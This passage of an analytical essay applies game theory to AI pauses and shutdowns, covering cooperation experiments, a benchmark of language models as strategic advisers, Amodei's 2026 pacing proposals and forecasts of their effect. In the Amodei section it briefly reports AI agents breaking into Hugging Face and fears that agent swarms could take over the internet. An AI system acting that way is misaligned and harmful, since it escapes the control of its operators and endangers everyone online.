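This doesn't prove that an early generous payment causes success, because the researchers did not control who made one. With so few groups, even the rise from two successes to six is not statistically significant by the usual standard. But the result supports the idea that a leader in AI may have to compensate a laggard, and suggests that the laggard may want some of the compensation early. The two sides may also disagree about what is fair. In a questionnaire, 90 percent of the poor players but only 62 percent of the rich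 ones agreed that the rich should pay more.

The experiment in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* let players share how they felt about the game and its prospects. This led cooperative players to keep paying for longer when their group fell behind, but committed free riders did not change their behaviour.

### From shared accounts to AI systems

A player in these experiments who pays nothing keeps their own money but takes nothing from anyone else, so the rival's advantage, a in the shutdown model, would be zero. To add rivalry, suppose each expensive chip that one of Barrett and Dannenberg's players held back also brought that player €1 at the others' expense. Holding back a chip would then be worth €1.95 instead of 95 cents, and the widest range of possible thresholds that allowed cooperation would fall from 15.8 chips to 7.7. The players who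 were told the threshold lay between 145 and 155, and who did fairly well, would be in a prisoner's dilemma, while those who knew it was 150 would still be in a coordination game.

Other players can also make up for one who pays too little, and some people exploit this. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016), players elected someone to act for them and tended to choose selfish representatives, who paid little and left fairer players to cover the shortfall. If the danger from AI depended on the total amount in use, voters might reward a government that behaved this way, because other countries could switch off more of theirs. If a single system could cause the catastrophe, nobody could make up for the operator that kept it running, so holding out would not help anyone.

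Paying a few euros a round is also more like halting one function or region at a time than like an emergency shutdown. Each player risks little at first and can stop paying if the others don't follow, but a fault that requires an immediate halt leaves no time to see whether rivals follow. Players cannot take a payment back, whereas an operator can reverse a halt, so an early payment may be a stronger signal.

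The stakes were small. Hurlstone's participants took home about A$20 on average, half of it for turning up. This could bias the results in either direction. People may be more generous when little money is at stake, but they may also take a real catastrophe more seriously than the loss of a few dollars.

Players in these experiments probably knew more about the risks they faced than AI operators do. Dannenberg and colleagues note that players in earlier studies of uncertain thresholds knew the odds. Nobody can give AI operators reliable odds. The paper also describes research on shared resources such as fisheries, in which people who were less sure of the resource's size tended to overestimate it and take too much. Operators unsure how much AI is safe might likewise overestimate the amount and use too much.

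The findings apply to pausing development if the threshold is a level of capability, and to switching off if the threshold is the amount or power of AI in use. In the experiments, however, the catastrophe could happen only once, at the end. A system in use may be dangerous every day, so operators who spend ten rounds building trust would face that danger the whole time.

### Language models as advisers

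Governments and companies may ask AI models for advice on decisions like these. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested what 15 language models would recommend in 1,535 invented situations, most with high stakes. They began with a catalogue of about 1,600 AI risks and had GPT-5.1 pick out the 604 that depended on the choices of several parties. These risks fitted three different games on average, which suggests that a general description of a danger seldom determines which game rivals are playing. GPT-5.1 then wrote a story for each game that a risk fitted.

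In one story, a defence minister has to choose between limiting autonomous weapons and speeding up their deployment. In another, which is closer to switching off a system in use, the security chiefs of two payment networks find that someone has altered their shared records. They can tell the regulator, which would freeze transactions, or keep quiet and let payments continue.

Each model advised both sides separately, without knowing what it had recommended to the other. Cobben and colleagues counted how often the two recommendations together produced the highest total payoff:

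| Game | Scenarios | Average of 15 models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | 47% | 2% (Grok 4.1 Fast) | 98% (Claude 4.5 Opus) |
| Assurance game | 317 | 57% | 20% (Grok 4.1 Fast) | 85% (Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3 8B) |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% | 36% (Qwen3 8B) | 92% (Claude 4.5 Opus) |

The remaining scenarios used three other games, and the average over all six was 61 percent. In the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, the best joint outcome is always for both sides to cooperate. The figure for chicken is slightly inflated, because in a third of those scenarios an outcome in which only one side backs down has the same total payoff.

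The models did worse in the assurance game than in chicken, which is odd because mutual cooperation is self-enforcing only in the assurance game. They may have been responding to how bad the worst outcome sounded. In the chicken stories, the worst outcome is a disaster that both sides cause together, while in the assurance stories it is being the only side to cooperate. A cautious adviser may therefore recommend the safe choice in the assurance stories, which is not to cooperate, to both sides.

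The advice also depended on the wording. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories for the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, the share of best joint outcomes fell by about 11 percentage points on average, though it barely changed for several models. When they removed the prisoner's dilemma stories and left only the payoffs, the models chose the equilibrium, in which both sides defect, 91 percent of the time. The same model might therefore advise officials to hold back if they describe a standoff in words, but to press ahead if they present it as a payoff table.

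The researchers also added promises, contracts, payments, penalties and a mediator to the stories, using six of the models. The mediator helped most, raising the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points. But this partly measures obedience, because the mediator told each side to take the cooperative action.

Promises and contracts made crashes more common in chicken. When a model was told that the other side had promised to back down, it often recommended pressing on. Both sides got the same message, so the share of scenarios ending in a crash rose from 6 to 26 percent. With a binding contract in place of a promise, the share was 38 percent. Reassuring signals can be dangerous in a game like chicken, and they did harm here even though the models had a full description of the game.

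None of this shows what governments would do. The models had nothing to lose and no voters or generals to answer to. They did not have to work out which game they were in, because each story included its narrator's ranking of the outcomes. They played only once, so they could not build trust or retaliate. The results may not describe current AI advisers for long, since providers had withdrawn two of the 15 models before Cobben and colleagues could repeat the tests.

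Rivals may also consult different models. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, the share of best outcomes fell by 6 percentage points on average, and the most cooperative models lost the most. If an operator's model nearly always recommends restraint, a rival that knows this can keep its own system running and expect the operator to switch off.

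## The 2026 calls to pace the frontier: conditional and unilateral pauses

A company that expects its rivals to exploit its restraint may offer to hold back only if they do too. In 2026 the heads of the largest American AI companies made offers of roughly this kind. Their proposals were about developing stronger AI, not about the models customers were already using.

### From an option to slow down to a slower pace

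In June, Anthropic called on developers to set up a way to slow or pause development in case AI systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage the risks. It also warned that one developer slowing down alone could leave everyone less safe, because less cautious developers might carry on, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026).

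In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The blogger Reece (2026) quotes its claim that society "may need the option to buy time". According to Fudenberg and Koh, the signatories wanted the US government to support international work on the tools for a slowdown. They were not yet asking for the slowdown itself. In March, Carlsmith (2026) had also argued for developing the ability to slow down, which *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* calls "building the brakes". Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was not writing on its behalf.

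Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet. His plan had three parts:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside inspectors roughly the access that an employee has.
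- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments because some such agreements are legally difficult.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators regardless of what its rivals did, but the limits on speed depended on others. Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training.

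Within a day, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with him, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Fudenberg and Koh name Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk among the supporters. Agreeing with an essay requires very little of them. Altman also said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's initial public offering. That is a larger sacrifice, but it doesn't slow any training.

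On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would let the government block dangerous training runs and releases. The legislation would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help develop the next one. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait voluntarily. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also postponed its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls this delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

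Forecasters expect these steps to gain little time. Lifland (2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Step | Lifland: delay to AI that can do nearly all office work | Gould and Bostock: delay to superintelligence |
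|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 3.5 months | 126 days |
| 90-day wait | About 5 months | Not estimated |

Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay would gain only two or three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. Waiting periods achieve little because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. The two sets of estimates rely on the same forecasting model, so their agreement is weak evidence, but both fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for.

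### What a conditional offer leaves open

Connor Martin, whom the Council on Foreign Relations interviewed, thinks the companies see their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. But that reluctance fits an assurance game at least as well, since in a prisoner's dilemma no assurance about the rival would be enough to make a company slow down.

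Anthropic's June warning raises the possibility that a careful company increases the harm by stopping alone, because its less careful rival is then sure to finish first. Suppose the expected harm is 4 if only the careful company continues, 10 if only its rival does, and 7 if both do. The next table compares a company whose private stake in continuing is 0 with one whose stake is 6 (v = 4 and a = 2, as before).

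| Outcome | Payoff with no private stake | Payoff with a private stake of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 | 0 |
| Both continue | −7 | −3 |
| It stops alone | −10 | −12 |
| It continues alone | −4 | 2 |

Both companies would rather that both stopped than that both continued, so either could sincerely offer to stop if others did. Either could also warn that stopping alone would backfire. But the company with no private stake is in an assurance game, while the other has the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma.

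To tell the two companies apart, one would have to know whether each would restart once its rivals had stopped and nobody could punish it. The company with no private stake would stay stopped, because restarting would lower its payoff from 0 to −4. The company with a private stake would restart and get 2. An inspector's confirmation that the rival had stopped would be enough to keep the first company stopped, but the second would also have to face a penalty of more than 2.

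Nobody has run this test, because the rivals have not stopped. Support for legislation is a poor substitute, because even a company in a prisoner's dilemma has good reason to want a law that binds everyone, which would raise its payoff from −3 to 0. Its support shows that it prefers mutual restraint, but not that it would keep to it voluntarily. Amodei's proposals combine inspectors with legal powers, so in principle they could work in either game.

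Amodei considers a full stop undesirable as well as infeasible, because AI has great benefits, authoritarian states might build it first, and he thinks companies can build it safely. His preferences about a full stop therefore look closer to deadlock, though he wants mutual restraint on speed. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue instead in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. That could be true in an assurance game, but not in a prisoner's dilemma played once.

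Amodei also makes a promise that doesn't depend on rivals. He writes that "we would stop" if Anthropic came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This can be reconciled with the June warning, because if nobody can build AI safely, it no longer helps for the careful company to finish first, and the only reason left to continue is the private stake. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with hardly any argument, that things will go well if everyone does their job. If no evidence would change that belief, the promise means little.

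### How two firms might pace themselves

Fudenberg and Koh wrote their model of two AI firms in response to the September essay. They use the model to examine whether firms that care only about profit could slow down without any government making them.

At any moment, each firm can set its speed anywhere from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and a year of racing adds one unit to its capability. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, which is less than 1. The hazard, or yearly chance of disaster, is zero until the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety research, and may then rise with the gap.

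Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit by α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers it by β, which is smaller than α. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows by α − β a year. If both move exactly as fast as safety research, at pace g, each firm's profit grows by g(α − β) a year and there is no risk.

Let g be 0.5, α be 0.10 and β be 0.06, and suppose the yearly hazard is the same however far the leader is ahead of safety. Racing together brings growth of 4 percent a year, and pacing together brings 2 percent. Both firms are better off pacing if the hazard is above 2 percent a year, because it then outweighs the extra growth from racing.

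This compares the value of two joint outcomes, which does not normally show whether either is an equilibrium. Here, pacing also becomes an equilibrium at the same 2 percent, because a firm that speeds up can't gain a lead. Its rival sees the change and speeds up too, so both end up racing. But racing remains an equilibrium past that point.

Suppose a firm is slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to the speed of safety research, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α, or 5 percent a year, and avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. The rival's progress hurts the leader equally whether or not it slows, so slowing down is worthwhile only if the hazard is above 5 percent.

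| Yearly hazard | In the example | Equilibrium | Closest game in the shutdown model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 2% | Racing only | Deadlock |
| Between the two cutoffs | 2% to 5% | Racing and pacing | Assurance game |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 5% | Pacing only | The leader slows down even if its rival races |

If the hazard rises with the leader's distance from safety, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an "effective hazard", and the cutoffs stay the same. The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make a race starting from the safety level equally valuable.

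The gap between the cutoffs, (1 − g)β, exists only because each firm's progress reduces the other's profits. If α were 0.20 and β 0.16, joint growth would still be 4 percent, but the firms could get stuck in a race at any hazard between 2 and 10 percent. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, to 1 and 2.5 percent if g is 0.75 and α and β keep their original values.

The model has no prisoner's dilemma, although people often describe the AI race as one. When pacing can't last, it is because both firms would rather race. Racing might still be bad for everyone else, since the firms count only their own lost profits. In the example, both firms would accept a hazard of 1.5 percent a year, which adds up to a 14 percent chance of disaster over a decade.

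Real AI companies are also growing much faster than 4 percent a year. If racing together raised profits by 40 percent a year, pacing would not begin to pay until the hazard reached 20 percent. This probably overstates the problem, because in the model, growth continues forever. But it suggests that firms are unlikely to slow down for the sake of their own profits during a boom.

### Why the follower keeps racing

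Even in the pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it catches up with the waiting leader, and then both pace themselves. A follower that ignores the leader's pause therefore may not be acting in bad faith. Because the follower would race to catch up in either equilibrium, the leader cannot tell which one they are in until it has lost its lead.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a leader exactly at the safety level slows down until its rival catches up, to find out whether the rival will join it in pacing. If the rival keeps racing, the leader resumes racing too, having lost about 1.5 percent of what it would have been worth if it had raced throughout. If the rival joins in, the leader is worth about 7 percent more than in a race. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile if the leader sees more than a 17 percent chance that the rival will join in.

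Firms can get so far ahead of safety research that they no longer want to pause. In the earlier example with a hazard of 3 percent, suppose firms discount future profits at 10 percent a year. Two firms that are level with each other but ahead of safety research will wait for it to catch up if that takes less than about 2.6 years. If it would take longer, both prefer to keep racing, because by waiting they would give up too much growth and still be exposed to the hazard.

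### Hidden capabilities

Fudenberg and Koh study secrecy by adding a fixed lag between developing a model and releasing it. A firm that races unseen during the lag can gain a lead that its rival can never close.

This temptation brings back the prisoner's dilemma. If the lag is too long, both firms would prefer to pace themselves, but each does better by secretly racing. For the example with a 10 percent discount rate, the model's formulas give these limits:

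| Yearly hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | None |
| 2.1% | 5 months |
| 2.5% | 2.2 years |
| 3% | 4.8 years |
| 5% or more | Any lag |

In this example, real lags of a few months would make pacing fail only near the lower cutoff. They matter more if profits respond faster to capability. If all the rates, including the hazard, were ten times as high, the limits would be a tenth as long, and the 4.8 years would become less than six months.

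Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the lag by revealing internal progress before release. This may be the most useful effect of Amodei's proposal, and a company can begin without waiting for its rivals. But the evaluators would have to tell those rivals what they see. Checking only whether a company follows its own safety rules would not shorten the lag.

Hidden research on algorithms adds to the problem between countries that distrust each other. As Carlsmith points out, better algorithms make any chips that escape inspection more dangerous, so an agreement may become less stable the longer it lasts.

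### Whether to stop before anyone else does

The public argument in the autumn was about companies that fear their own technology. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) opposed the view that they should simply stop, which he calls "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" (SURA). According to Alexander, SURA's supporters believe that careful companies and countries must stop even if their rivals race on, and that worried employees should resign.

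Alexander's first choice, Plan A, is a global pause, preferably lasting decades. If that fails, under Plan C the careful companies would build as large a lead as they can and then pause together for as long as it lasts. They would spend that time on alignment research, helped by AI close to superintelligence, and release their own system just before the less careful companies caught up. Alexander argues that calls to stop now weaken Plan C and do little for Plan A.

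This combines two games. The careful companies are in an assurance game with each other, since each would pause if the others did. The less careful companies will race whatever happens. In the figures used above, a careful company facing them gets −10 if it stops and −7 if it continues, so it continues even if it has no selfish reason to.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replied that Alexander had attacked the weakest version of the idea. In Irving's version, a company stops its largest training runs, and perhaps smaller capabilities research too. It defines the pause to suit its own teams and moves the staff to alignment research and products, so it isn't switching off the models it sells. If other companies don't follow, it resumes training.

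How good this gamble is depends on what would be lost if the pause failed. Suppose a careful company has a six-month lead, a month of alignment research now is worth half as much as a month later with near-superintelligent AI, and persuading everyone to pause would be worth 12 of those later months.

| What the company does | Loss if nobody follows, in months of late research | Chance of success needed |
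|---|---|---|
| Pauses for 1 month, then resumes | 0.5 | 4% |
| Pauses for 6 months, then resumes | 3 | 20% |
| Stops for good | 6 | 33% |

These figures are invented, but they show why Alexander and Irving can each be right about the version they have in mind. However, a one-month pause may have less than a 4 percent chance of bringing in the others, because a halt that gives up little is not very convincing, as with the Soviet test moratorium.

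A company could instead promise to stop if its rivals did. This seems safer than stopping first, because the company gives up nothing unless its rivals stop. Irving argues that companies would find such a promise no easier to agree to, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals were doing and why, and companies rarely do that. Fudenberg and Koh's follower, for example, races at first whether or not it means to cooperate, so its early racing doesn't reveal its intentions.

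Promises of this kind can also fail to produce a pause, because two companies that each promise to stop once the other has stopped can both keep their word and go on training forever. Something has to trigger the pause, such as an agreed date or one company's decision to go first. In an earlier scheme, *Coordinated Pausing*, the trigger is a model failing an evaluation for dangerous capabilities. Its developer then pauses certain work, and other developers pause related work once they are notified. Developers don't have to guess each other's motives, but they do have a reason to avoid tests they might fail.

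Irving's pause suits an assurance game in which a company doesn't yet know whether its rivals are willing to pause. In a prisoner's dilemma, the option to resume would at least limit the company's loss, but in chicken its rivals wouldn't believe it would resume.

### Replies from outside the companies

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts that a global pause is unlikely and that much of the hope may lie in Plan C. But Mowshowitz thinks reasonable calls to stop would probably help Plan C too, though the effect is uncertain, and argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. This treats stopping as close to a dominant strategy, partly on moral grounds, so a rival's decision to carry on is not by itself a good enough excuse.

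Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to the way Plan C divides companies into careful and careless ones. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) argues that Plan C is in practice the same as an openly nationalistic race, because under both, the good side is supposed to speed up before the bad side becomes dangerous. He wants people to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same.

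The payoffs above show the force of this objection. Suppose two companies each believe that they are the careful one, with harms of 4, 10 and 7. Each would stop if it were more than 43 percent sure that the other would, but each thinks its rival is reckless and carries on. If both followed Buterin's rule, both would stop, as they would with a penalty in a prisoner's dilemma or with trust in an assurance game. The rule doesn't protect a company whose rival rejects it, which is the case that worries Alexander.

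Alexander answers that failing to get a bargain is no reason to surrender, in a passage that Pace (2026) quotes at length in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. A country may want everyone to give up nuclear weapons and still refuse to give up its own while its enemies keep theirs. Pace offers a different comparison, in which drug cartels are arming to overthrow Mexico's government and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to restore democracy later. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

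The two comparisons make different assumptions about enforcement. Alexander's nuclear powers have no authority above them, whereas Pace's militias face a government that can punish both. American AI companies are in the militias' position if Washington chooses to act, and a law could spare them the choice between racing and surrendering. The United States and China are in the same position as the nuclear powers.

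Lifland's proposal addresses that harder case. He would have American developers pause research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. The government would then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Development would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing the lead. Lifland thinks the world needs many years to make superintelligence safe, far more than the American lead could provide, so he is less hopeful than Amodei about a slowdown at home.

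Lifland sees the pause partly as a way to find out whether China is willing to stop. China might have assurance preferences, or racing might be its dominant strategy. Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, which limits how long the pause could safely last if Lifland is right about the danger of losing. China's response would also be hard to interpret, because a country that is behind might keep developing during the pause and still be willing to stop once it had caught up.

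### Withdrawing the newest model

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms whose AI capabilities have advanced too far ahead of safety research stay in danger during a pause because they can't make their AI less capable. If both firms switched off their newest models and went back to older ones, the danger would end immediately.

Suppose the hazard is 3 percent a year, the other figures are as before, and safety research needs one more year to catch up with two level firms. Each could keep its newest model in use during that year, or withdraw it and restore its capabilities gradually as safety research allows. The payoffs below are in years of current profit, compared with a year in which nobody withdraws anything and there is no danger:

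| Choice of one firm | Rival withdraws its model | Rival keeps its model in use |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw | −0.01 | −0.37 |
| Keep in use | −0.33 | −0.35 |

This is an assurance game, because a single advanced model causes all the danger. A firm should withdraw its model if it thinks its rival is more than about 7 percent likely to do the same. But the example assumes that few customers care which firm has the better model. If being the only firm to keep its newest model brought a firm more than about four extra months of profit, it would keep the model even if its rival withdrew theirs, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

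Anthropic's warning about acting alone is also weaker for models already in use. A careful company may prevent harm by being first to build superintelligence, but running its own chatbot doesn't make a rival's any safer. The main exception is defence, since Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best tools against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. A company that gave this as its reason for refusing to halt could keep the model running for defensive work and stop all other uses.
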